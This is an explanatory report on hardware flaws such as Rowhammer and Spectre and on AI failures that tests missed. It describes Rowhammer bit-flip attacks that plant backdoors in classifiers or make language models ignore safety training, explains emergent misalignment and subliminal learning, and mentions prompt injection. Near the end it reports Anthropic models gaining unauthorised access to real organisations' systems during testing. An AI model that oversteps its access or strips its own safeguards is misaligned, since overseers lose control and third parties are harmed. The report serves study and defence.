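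Marazzi and colleagues concluded from Phoenix that a defence of this kind is "mandatory" for future devices, but adoption has been slow. In a post published before Phoenix was presented in May 2026, Google, which helped to develop PRAC, wrote that DDR5 systems in use did not support it, but that LPDDR6 and later versions of DDR5 would. In August, Lin and colleagues still listed PRAC among the defences that could be adopted against GPUThor. Even simpler measures have taken years. Refresh Management, an earlier feature of the DDR5 standard, gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when activity is heavy. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, Sims cites studies indicating that DDR5 processors had yet to implement it.

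PRAC slows programs down even when nobody is attacking. The chip has to read, increase and write back a counter every time a program opens a row, so each row takes longer to close. In simulations published in 2025, the average slowdown was about 10%, and researchers have proposed versions that reduce it by updating the counters less often.

The alerts were added to stop Rowhammer from changing data, but they also create a small side channel like those in caches. When one program's accesses push a counter over the limit, the pause delays other programs, which can measure the delay. An attacker can open a row repeatedly until its counter is just below the limit, let the victim run, and then count how many more activations it takes to cause an alert. This shows how often the victim opened that row. In 2025 researchers used such delays, in an attack called PRACLeak, to recover secret keys from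 vulnerable encryption software. A program can also cause alerts on purpose to slow down everyone else on the machine.

PRAC also works only if the manufacturer sets the limit below the number of activations that can flip the weakest cell, which is hard to measure. Counting activations alone underestimates the risk from RowPress, which needs few of them. Refreshing the neighbours of a frequently activated row does not protect the more distant cells that ColumnDisturb affects.

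## What harm is known

The claims that a flaw exists, that somebody can exploit it, and that it has caused damage each need their own evidence, though people who discuss these flaws often treat them as one. Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that Rowhammer exists, and Seaborn and Dullien showed a year later that an attacker could exploit it. Evidence of damage would be a victim who lost data or money to such an attack. The repairs have made many computers slower, but the defence caused this, so it isn't evidence of damage from an attack.

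As of October 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of criminals or a state using Spectre, Meltdown or related processor flaws against a victim. The same seems to be true of Rowhammer.

### Official records and the VirusTotal exploit

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of flaws that attackers have used, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which had 1,401 entries in August 2025. CISA also labels individual flaws, and GCVE's record for Spectre variant 1 (CVE-2017-5753) includes a CISA label of 28 May 2026 that reads "Exploitation: none". A flaw with this label should not be in the catalogue. The label can't mean that nobody has written an exploit, because the same record links to published attack code. It also doesn't cover Meltdown or Spectre variant 2, which have their own CVE numbers.

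In February 2021 somebody uploaded working Spectre exploits for Linux and Windows to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many virus scanners. The security researcher Julien Voisin analyzed the Linux exploit in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021). It uses variant 1 to read a file that the user isn't allowed to open. It finds the kernel's record of the file system, then the entry for the file, then the file's contents in memory, which it copies out. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* reports that the Linux exploit could copy /etc/shadow, the file of password hashes that Trujillo and Yan later targeted with TONTOU.

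The exploits came from CANVAS, a commercial product that the security company Immunity makes for testing a client's defences, according to SecurityWeek. BornCity's *Spectre Exploits for Linux and Windows found on VirusTotal* adds that no virus scanner recognised them before Voisin's post. The Record found no evidence of their use in an attack and pointed out that a professional tester might have uploaded them. A longer extract of its article, which Reutemann posted to a mailing list, describes earlier samples as harmless variations of code that the discoverers of Spectre and Meltdown had published. By 2021, a company had included Spectre exploits in a commercial product and a copy had leaked, but no victim is known.

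### An old flaw in public clouds

Cloud companies still run many older Intel processors with L1TF, the flaw behind Foreshadow. It lets a virtual machine read data from the L1 cache, and the companies repaired it in software. The host clears the cache before it runs a virtual machine, and it doesn't let virtual machines share a core if their owners don't trust each other. But the host's kernel can still run on one of a core's two threads while a customer's virtual machine runs on the other. Linux's documentation called it "debatable" whether anyone could exploit this in practice.

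In 2025, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed in *Rain* that an attacker's virtual machine could read data from its host. The attack needs only half of the variant 1 pattern: a bounds check followed by one read, without the second read that would leave a trace of the secret. Such code is common because it is harmless by itself. One thread of the attacker's virtual machine calls the host's kernel in a way that makes it speculatively read an address the attacker chose. This brings the data into the L1 cache, where the attacker's other thread uses L1TF to read it before the host clears the cache.

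On Google's cloud, the researchers obtained the private key of a web server in another virtual machine in 15 hours on average. An attacker with this key could impersonate the website. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack read memory at about one byte per second, with about half the bytes wrong on Google's machines. The key was only 256 bytes long, so the main difficulty was finding it among hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The researchers followed the kernel's internal pointers from their own virtual machine to the victim's, checking along the way that they had reached the kind of data they expected.

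On Amazon's cloud, the same method reached only the host's own data, including a list of the other virtual machines. Amazon removes other customers' memory from the host kernel's map of physical memory, so the kernel couldn't load it by mistake.

Both companies gave the researchers permission and free access. The researchers used machines reserved for them, so no real customer's data was at risk, and both companies confirmed that shared machines have the same hardware and software. Neither company gave the researchers inside information about its systems. Versions of the attack ran for weeks, and neither company's monitoring detected them.

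Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers and paid over $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. Linux developers have removed the code that the attack used, and Google has added a broader defence. The danger to home users is much smaller. The researchers explain in SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* that cloud companies are exposed because their business is running strangers' code on shared machines.

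### Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' small JavaScript programs on its servers. It puts thousands of customers in the same process so that their programs start quickly, even though browser makers had moved websites into separate processes because of Spectre. Cloudflare relied instead on a frozen clock, a ban on extra threads and a detector called Dynamic Process Isolation, which monitors the processor's event counters and moves suspicious programs to their own process. Cloudflare had written that this happens before an attack has time to leak any bits.

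Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, found this defence insufficient. The team, which included Cloudflare employees, attacked the production service in four steps:

1. The attacking program calls the victim's program, and Cloudflare usually starts it in the same process.
2. The attacker exchanges messages with another server and uses them as a clock.
3. This clock can't measure the few nanoseconds between a cache hit and a miss. The attacker therefore uses a pattern of reads in which one cached line causes many further misses, and repeats it until the difference is about a millisecond.
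4. A steady stream of messages keeps the program running, for more than 20 hours if necessary. The detector moved programs only after they had finished, so it would have acted too late.

The messages also helped hide the attack, because the detector divided the number of wrong predictions by a count that network traffic increases. This made the attacking program look like an ordinary program with heavy network use.

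The attack leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy. At that rate, reading 100 bytes takes 67 seconds. The earlier attack that had led Cloudflare to build the detector leaked 120 bits per hour, so the new one was 360 times as fast. The researchers read a login token they had placed in their own program and did not access any customer's data.

The test conditions favoured the attack. The researchers kept both programs and the clock on one machine and ran the tests at night, when the processor was only 10% to 25% busy. For one test, Cloudflare added a debugging aid that revealed a memory address. The first stage of the attack failed more often when the machine was busier, though a real attacker could partly avoid this by choosing a region where it was night.

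In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen write that Cloudflare found no indicators of active exploitation over the last three years. Cloudflare's detector missed the attack in their paper, so this finding is reassuring only if the company had another way to notice attacks. They don't explain what else it checked.

Cloudflare has since improved the detector and reduced programs' use of full memory addresses, which the attack relied on. In September 2025 it began to lock each program's memory with a hardware key. Only about 12 keys are available for thousands of programs, so Cloudflare rotates them so that programs close together in memory never share one. Random assignment would block 11 out of 12 attempts to read another program's memory. Schwarzl and Pedersen do not regard the keys as a complete defence against Spectre.

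### How many ordinary computers have Rowhammer errors

Most of what is known about Rowhammer comes from laboratories. According to TU Graz, most of the studies that its researchers and their colleagues analysed had tested only one system. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, therefore asked volunteers to test their own computers. They handed out about 3,000 USB drives at conferences and universities. A computer started from one of these drives works out which addresses share a memory bank, then runs up to seven existing Rowhammer programs.

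Between 30 December 2024 and 30 June 2025, volunteers sent in 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Bits flipped on 93 of the computers (11.3%). The table counts sets of results, so some computers appear more than once.

| Type of memory | Sets of results | Sets with bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 302 | 82 (27.2%) |
| DDR4 | 502 | 44 (8.8%) |
| DDR5 | 83 | 0 |
| Other or unidentified | 119 | 0 |

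Heckel and colleagues consider these figures too low. The program worked out the memory addresses in only 453 cases, and five of the seven Rowhammer tools can't run without them. The paper reports bit flips in 27.8% of these 453 cases, but that percentage counts all 126 cases with flips. Its other figures imply that the program had failed to work out the addresses in 29 of the 126, which leaves 97 out of 453, or 21%.

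The study also left out the one tool known to work well on AMD processors, and that tool had flipped bits on DDR5 too. Finding no bit flips on DDR5 is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially since Phoenix later succeeded against DDR5. Bits flipped in 4.7% of three-hour tests and 30.7% of 60-hour tests, but the two groups are not directly comparable because the 60-hour tests used computers in teaching rooms at the researchers' own institution.

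The volunteers were mostly security researchers, students and enthusiasts, and nobody knows how many people ran the test without sending in the results. This could bias the figure either way. Enthusiasts may own newer computers than most people, but people whose computers failed the test may have been more likely to report it.

The study may overstate the danger in one respect. All the tools that worked well on DDR4 need one-gigabyte blocks of memory, which an attacker usually can't get without administrator rights. The researchers also looked only for bit flips and did not try to use them in an attack. Their figure of 11.3% is a low estimate of how many computers have the flaw, but it doesn't measure how many an attacker could take over.

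### Why there are no known attacks

Attackers have easier methods, which probably explains most of the lack of known attacks. But companies have been so poor at detecting test attacks that a few skilled attackers could have gone unnoticed.

An attacker who can use one of the 1,401 flaws in CISA's catalogue has little reason to spend 15 hours stealing one key. This explains well why ordinary criminals would avoid hardware attacks, but it is less convincing for an attacker who wants data from a well-defended cloud, where easier methods may not work. If the explanation is correct, the first confirmed hardware attacks should be against such targets. Investigators could look for them in break-ins where they have found no software flaw or stolen password.

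Spectre and Meltdown attacks leave little trace because they only read data. Google, Amazon and Cloudflare all failed to notice test attacks on their own services. Suppose a company detects each attack with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all of n attacks is

(1 − d)^n

The chance of missing all of ten attacks is about 0.1% if d is 0.5, but it is 100% if d is 0, in which case a lack of reports is no evidence that there were no attacks. Companies could estimate d by running unannounced test attacks on their own systems. If they detected most of these and still saw no real ones, hidden attacks would be a much less likely explanation for the lack of reports. A working Spectre exploit among tools leaked or seized from criminal or state groups would suggest that somebody had found a use for it. Rowhammer is harder to hide because it changes data, which can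 crash programs and add to the error counts on machines with ECC.

Repairs must have prevented some attacks, especially the original Meltdown attack, but they can't be the whole explanation. Hertogh and colleagues got past the repairs for L1TF, and SecurityWeek wrote in 2021 that many devices probably remained vulnerable to Spectre. If repairs were the main reason, attackers should have gone after unrepaired machines. Investigators could test this by comparing repaired and unrepaired machines, if they had a detector that worked on both.

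The need for laboratory conditions is a bigger obstacle for Rowhammer than for Spectre. The tools in the volunteer study failed on most computers when no expert was there to adjust them, and finding a bit flip is only the first part of an attack. The cloud tests are evidence that difficult conditions don't explain the lack of known Spectre and L1TF attacks, because the researchers succeeded on production systems, and in Google's case without inside knowledge. A fairer test would run complete attacks from ordinary user accounts on a random sample of computers, with the owners' consent. If most succeeded, difficult conditions could no longer explain the lack of known attacks.

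## Kinds of AI failure that were found late

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer, so there is no manual describing what the finished network will do. Developers therefore rely on tests, mostly with new examples that resemble the training data. Researchers later found several failures that these tests did not cover.

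### Adversarial examples

People who built image classifiers assumed that two images a person can't tell apart would get the same label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this was false. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

    make ‖r‖ as small as possible, subject to f(x + r) = l

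Here f is the network, ‖r‖ is the size of the change, and every pixel has to stay within its normal range. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they used an approximate search that balanced the size of the change against how far the network's output was from l.

The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. Random changes are far less harmful. One network for handwritten digits got every image wrong after an average change of 0.058, but random noise five times as strong caused errors on only 5% of images, so a tester who added noise would have concluded that the network was robust.

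Images altered to fool one digit-recognition network also fooled a second, smaller one 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never did. Some even fooled a network trained on an entirely separate set of images, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is that networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose a classifier adds up 150,528 pixel values (an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours), each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 4/255, always in the direction that raises the sum, changes the total by

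150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by only about 0.06. The attacker changes each pixel by the same small amount, but chooses the directions so that the changes all add up.

The simplest classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled were weighted sums of this kind, and the digits came from MNIST, a dataset published in 1998, so somebody could probably have found the failure about 15 years earlier.

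The most widely studied repair is adversarial training, in which developers generate such images during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Many other defences were weaker than their inventors had believed. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences in 2020 using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. All but one were less robust than first reported, eight of them by more than 30 percentage points.

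*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust classifiers published up to 2024. The first row below covers CIFAR-10, small images in ten categories, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The second covers ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 categories, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel.

| Test | Robust classifiers | Average accuracy on normal images | Average accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier on normal images |
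|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the review got 93.6% of normal images right and 75.3% under attack. More than a decade after the discovery, an attacker could therefore still make it fail on about a quarter of images with changes that are hard to see. Its robustness also came with lower accuracy on normal images, with an error rate of 6.4% compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

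These figures cover only small changes to existing images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) instead used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers in the study matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

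The average in that result had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture and each person had to agree with exactly one of them. The result shows only that people did not consistently side with any one of the four classifiers. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Training against small changes has evidently not taught these classifiers to sort images as people do.

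### Emergent misalignment

Developers often adapt a finished language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour outside that task, although it had seemed reasonable to assume that the changes would mainly be limited to it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws, and that the models then also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

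In two control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The second result suggests that the flawed code was not enough by itself, and that the context in which the model learned to write it also mattered.

A test of the fine-tuned model's coding would not have revealed the problem, since its harmful answers were about other subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and compared scores on six sets of test questions. Misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, rose on all six, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on questions about deception. Betley and colleagues' result was public by July 2025, so the failure had existed in this version for less than a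 year. Older models may have had it for longer.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, caused more misalignment than fine-tuning it on insecure code. Each field's training set had 6,000 questions. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for a person checking the training data to spot.

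However, the effect varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also tested 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. It trained each model twice from different random starting points, and only two became significantly misaligned both times. It recommends stopping fine-tuning earlier as a remedy.

Another common remedy is to mix harmless examples into the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that this can hide the problem without removing it. In its experiments, models were fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with helpful and honest answers in various proportions. The models looked normal in standard tests at every proportion. But when the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives before a conversation) concerned coding, they gave harmful answers again, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose.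 The same pattern appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Other apparent repairs may depend on trivial details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once. This turned out to be largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could misalign a model, realign it and misalign it again several times. They concluded that the effect is more brittle than earlier work had implied.

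There are two main explanations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traces the effect to features inside the model that correspond to kinds of character, so a model that learns to give bad advice takes on the character of somebody who would. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated most, and that further training made them worse. Both findings fit the second explanation. But if any further training eroded the safety training, training on secure code should have done so too, and it did not. Fine-tuning a model that has never had safety training would be a useful test. If erosion is the cause, such a model should change much less, because it has little alignment to lose.

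*An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of the effect. For now, developers can't reliably detect it by inspecting the model's internals and have to look for it in the model's answers.

### Subliminal learning

Developers also train language models on text written by other models. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can sometimes learn a trait from such text even when the text contains no sign of it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Developers who rely on filtering the text for harmful content assume that this can't happen.

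Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeated it with two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3-4B. It works like this:

1. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
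3. They fine-tune a second copy, the student, on these numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and count how often the answers mention cats.

The student sometimes picks up the preference, and has even opened an answer with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues saw this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. They found it in Qwen for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

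Nief and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is a table of original weights, the new table is

    W + (α / r) × B × A

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536.

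The preference passed to the student only at some ranks, and usually only if the student had the same system prompt in training and in the test. The table shows how often a Qwen student mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher with a preference for them. Training always used Qwen's default system prompt. Without fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

| LoRA rank | Test with the same prompt | Test with no system prompt |
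|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models, so they missed preferences for some animals that pass to the student more easily at higher ranks. The prompt can matter even more than the rank. When the training and test prompts both identified the model as ChatGPT, a student at rank 8 mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time.

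Nief and colleagues then switched the correction on and off at individual words. Most of the effect remained when the correction was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and most of it disappeared when the correction was active everywhere except that word. The student had apparently learned to reproduce the teacher's slight bias towards certain numbers whenever it saw the name, and acquired the preference along with that bias. Schrodi and colleagues similarly found that the effect is transmitted through the few places in the data where the teacher and the student would have chosen different digits, and that it disappears if training skips them.

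Subliminal learning disappeared under full fine-tuning, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any LoRA rank. Meta's Llama 3.1 did not show the effect either. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA. Their evidence is convincing for the open models they tested, but it can't settle whether the same explanation applies to the original results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers. It also gives limited reassurance to the many developers who use LoRA.

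LoRA was published by 2022, so anyone using it could have run this experiment up to about three years before Cloud and colleagues did. There is no general fix yet. Filtering could not help in this experiment, since the filter had already removed everything except numbers. Changing the system prompt may only hide the trait, much as ordinary questions failed to reveal misalignment in the models trained on mixed data. Developers can at least test a fine-tuned model with the prompt used in its training, which would have exposed the failure in both cases.

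### Weights that change after testing

All these failures were already in the weights during testing. Tests of an AI model also assume that the weights used later are the same ones that passed. Rowhammer breaks this assumption because it can flip bits in memory, where the weights are held while the model runs.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) traces the method behind bit-flip attacks to a 2019 study by Rakin and colleagues, which assumed that the attacker could flip any chosen bit. In 2020, Yao and colleagues used real Rowhammer flips to attack a neural network in a computer's main memory. The oldest memory known to have the Rowhammer flaw had gone on sale about ten years earlier.

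GPUHammer extended Rowhammer to graphics memory. Lin and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. Five of the bits in each weight form an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and far outweighs the values added to it. One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

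The published figures are the best of 50 attempts per model, each with the flip in a different weight. The 50 attempts took about 30 minutes. Reporting the best one overstates the attack only slightly, since eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Other conditions restricted the attack more. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080, and none of their flips fell on the critical bit of 32-bit weights. The attacker also had to share the GPU with the victim, and ECC had to be off, although Lin and colleagues later got past ECC with GPUThor.

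A backdoor is harder to notice than a fall in accuracy to 0.1%, because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* introduced OneFlip, an attack that needs only one flipped bit to plant a backdoor in a model with full-precision weights. In practice, hammering a row also flips other weak cells in it. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules. On the worst module, the attack left a small classifier with 64.2% accuracy, and the trigger worked only 66.7% of the time.

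ROBBIN, published in August 2026, uses the extra flips. The attacker first hammers the computer's memory to map which cells flip and in which direction. A program then matches parts of the model to the pages of memory where the flips would most help the attacker, counting every flip each page will produce. The attacker gets the operating system to put those parts in the chosen pages, then hammers the pages. On all three modules, a small trigger patch in the corner of the image made the classifiers give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%.

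The flips account for only part of that 90%. Without them, the patch still fooled the smaller classifier, ResNet-20, in 49% to 62% of cases, depending on the format of its weights. The attacker also needs a copy of the model, a program on the same machine and time to map the memory beforehand. Most of the tests used small classifiers on CIFAR-10, though a larger one on ImageNet gave similar results. Roy and colleagues left language models to later work.

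Reloading the model from disk removes both the backdoor and the evidence of it, so an investigator who loads a fresh copy will find nothing wrong. Roy and colleagues propose keeping weights out of memory pages with weak cells. Doing so reduced the trigger's success to what the patch achieved alone, but between 7% and 61% of the pages on their modules had weak cells. Checking accuracy while the model runs might also help, since ResNet-20's accuracy fell by about five percentage points. But *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) warns that a fall in accuracy does not fully describe what a flipped bit does to a language model.

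Other researchers have extended these attacks to language models. In 2025 Coalson and colleagues used flips in GPU memory to make models ignore their safety training. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks* considers flips in the temporary data that a server shares among users' requests that begin with the same text. These flips are simulated, but they pose a practical problem because a check on the model's weights would not detect them. Liu and Chen (2026) propose a defence in *Rotated Robustness* that doesn't require retraining.

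### Which of these are new classes

*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several stages. It describes two ways to attack them by flipping bits and claims to reveal "a new class of security risks". A new target or a new kind of damage is not enough to support that claim, because weaknesses in the same class share a cause. A failure belongs to a new class if completely repairing the known flaws would not have fixed it. It should also recur in different models, since otherwise it may be a peculiarity of one.

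| Failure | Would repairing known flaws have stopped it? | Does it recur in different models? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | No | Yes, in every one tried | New class in 2013 |
| Emergent misalignment | Disputed | In some | Probably a new class |
| Subliminal learning | No | In some, under narrow conditions | New, but perhaps a small class |
| Bit flips in weights, temporary data or agents | Yes | Yes | New instances of Rowhammer |

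By this standard, the attacks on agents are not a new class, because memory that never flipped a bit would stop them as well as GPUHammer and ROBBIN. As long as no such memory exists, the attacks on agents may still need separate defences.

Subliminal learning resembles data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The standard repair for poisoning is to find and remove those examples, but subliminal learning involves none. It is weakest on the second test, because the effect disappears with a different rank or prompt and nobody has found it in Llama 3.1.

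The judgement on emergent misalignment could change, depending on its cause. If it happens because fine-tuning erodes safety training, it would be a severe case of an older problem, and a method that protected this training would stop it. If models instead take on a different character, protecting what they learned earlier may not be enough.

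## Can the hardware record tell us about undiscovered AI failures?

People who worry about undiscovered AI failures sometimes point to computer security as a warning. Applied to Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer, their argument runs as follows:

1. Processors and memory chips in very wide use, which manufacturers had tested heavily, contained whole flaw classes that nobody had publicly described.
2. The tests missed these flaws because they covered only the behaviour that designers had specified and the conditions they expected.
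3. Developers specify AI systems less completely than engineers specify hardware.
4. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is safe.

The history of the flaws supports the first two premises, although Spectre worked within the rules in the manual and Rowhammer violated one that tests had not checked rigorously enough. The third premise is easy to defend because no manual describes what a trained network will do. The conclusion concerns only how much a clean record should reassure people, and gives no reason to expect any particular hidden failure.

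A recent AI case fits the second premise. In several cybersecurity tests, models made by the AI company Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In its 2026 assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents and that other gaps probably remain, but it did not consider them a new kind of misalignment. The incidents therefore show that tests can miss how severe a known kind of failure is, but they don't show that tests can miss a whole kind of failure.

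### Who makes the argument

In *Security Mindset*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a security professional writing as elspood claims that a system not designed to withstand a certain failure will have that failure. They used to ask software teams for at least three ways to misuse every new feature. According to elspood, AI research needs both people who can imagine entirely new classes of failure and mathematical methods for problems nobody has thought of yet.

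The claim is too strong as a general rule. Meta released Llama 3.1 about a year before Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, so nobody can have designed the model to resist it, yet the model did not show the effect. elspood's practical experience is more persuasive. One organisation had the same website vulnerability every year because its developers blocked each attack that elspood reported without fixing the cause. The repairs to Spectre variant 2 followed a similar pattern. elspood adds that people often need many examples before they see what a proper fix looks like, and that AI researchers may not get many.

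Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a related argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, and advises designers to remove assumptions from that story. For example, a cautious programmer might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key, but the system is then safe only if nobody finds the key. Storing only hashes of the passwords removes that assumption, because the computer can check a password without keeping a key that could recover it.

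His follow-up, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, explains why ordinary testing is falsely reassuring. Testing removes the bugs that many users run into but leaves those that appear only when somebody searches for them. The old test for disturbance errors in memory, which used a thousand writes, is a good example.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued with Max Tegmark in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people can control very capable AI only if they can prove it is safe. In a later online discussion, Omohundro noted that chip companies already use mathematical proofs, but mostly to check that digital circuits compute correctly. These proofs don't cover Rowhammer, which comes from the physics of the memory cells. He suggested that a full solution to Rowhammer would probably need a formal model of a chip's materials and electromagnetic behaviour. Engineers might then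 identify every dangerous pattern of memory accesses and translate programs into equivalent ones that avoid those patterns.

But such a proof would be only as reliable as its physical model. A model based on the 2014 experiments would have treated RowPress as harmless, and the leading models were still incomplete in 2026. Omohundro's example therefore supports his criticism of existing proofs better than it supports his remedy.

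### Is Rowhammer a fair example?

Some commenters on LessWrong object that people cite Rowhammer without considering how hard it is to use. One, who had worked on hardware and software systems, wrote that researchers had reproduced the attack dozens of times in eight years, but nobody had seen it used against a real victim. This commenter argued that such attacks work only if the target runs a stranger's code, and that they don't prove security is hopeless.

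The commenter is right about the lack of known attacks, which continued even twelve years after the 2014 paper, and this is a good reason not to infer disaster from the existence of a flaw. But the argument above depends only on testing having missed the flaw, which is true however many people have exploited it.

Browsers and cloud companies routinely run code written by strangers. Language models have a similar exposure because they often process text from websites and emails that somebody else wrote. In a prompt injection attack, that text contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them.

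The known AI failures have also been much easier to trigger than Rowhammer. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, and training a model on 6,000 wrong answers can cause emergent misalignment. An undiscovered AI failure might be as hard to trigger as Rowhammer, but these cases give little reason to assume so.

### The demand for a demonstration

Other critics cite a computer security norm, "POC or GTFO", which roughly means "show a proof of concept or go away". They argue that nobody should believe in a danger until somebody has demonstrated it, because people can imagine far more dangers than exist. One of them contrasted Rowhammer with Meltdown, which Intel had to take seriously because researchers could show it reading passwords from another program.

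Defenders of the security argument reply that the norm of asking for a demonstration suits claims that a program has a particular vulnerability. They argue that anyone who claims a program almost certainly has no vulnerabilities needs strong evidence, even if sceptics haven't found a flaw.

The critics answer that this scepticism was justified in software, where many claims of perfect security had proved false, but that AI had no such history. This argument has weakened because researchers have since found several kinds of failure that AI developers' tests did not cover.

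Security professionals sometimes act before anyone has demonstrated an attack. Mozilla's developers treat Firefox crashes that show signs of memory corruption as security flaws, because they presume somebody could exploit at least some of them. They can presume this with confidence because attackers have exploited many similar bugs. Cryptographers held a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, although the best demonstration of the relevant method at the time had only factored 15 into 3 × 5.

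The norm of insisting on a working demonstration can mislead. Anyone who followed it in July 2017 would have dismissed the idea behind Meltdown when Fogh's attempt failed, but other researchers made it work within six months. Demonstrations can also show that a danger is narrower than people feared. When Nief and colleagues repeated the subliminal learning experiment, the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

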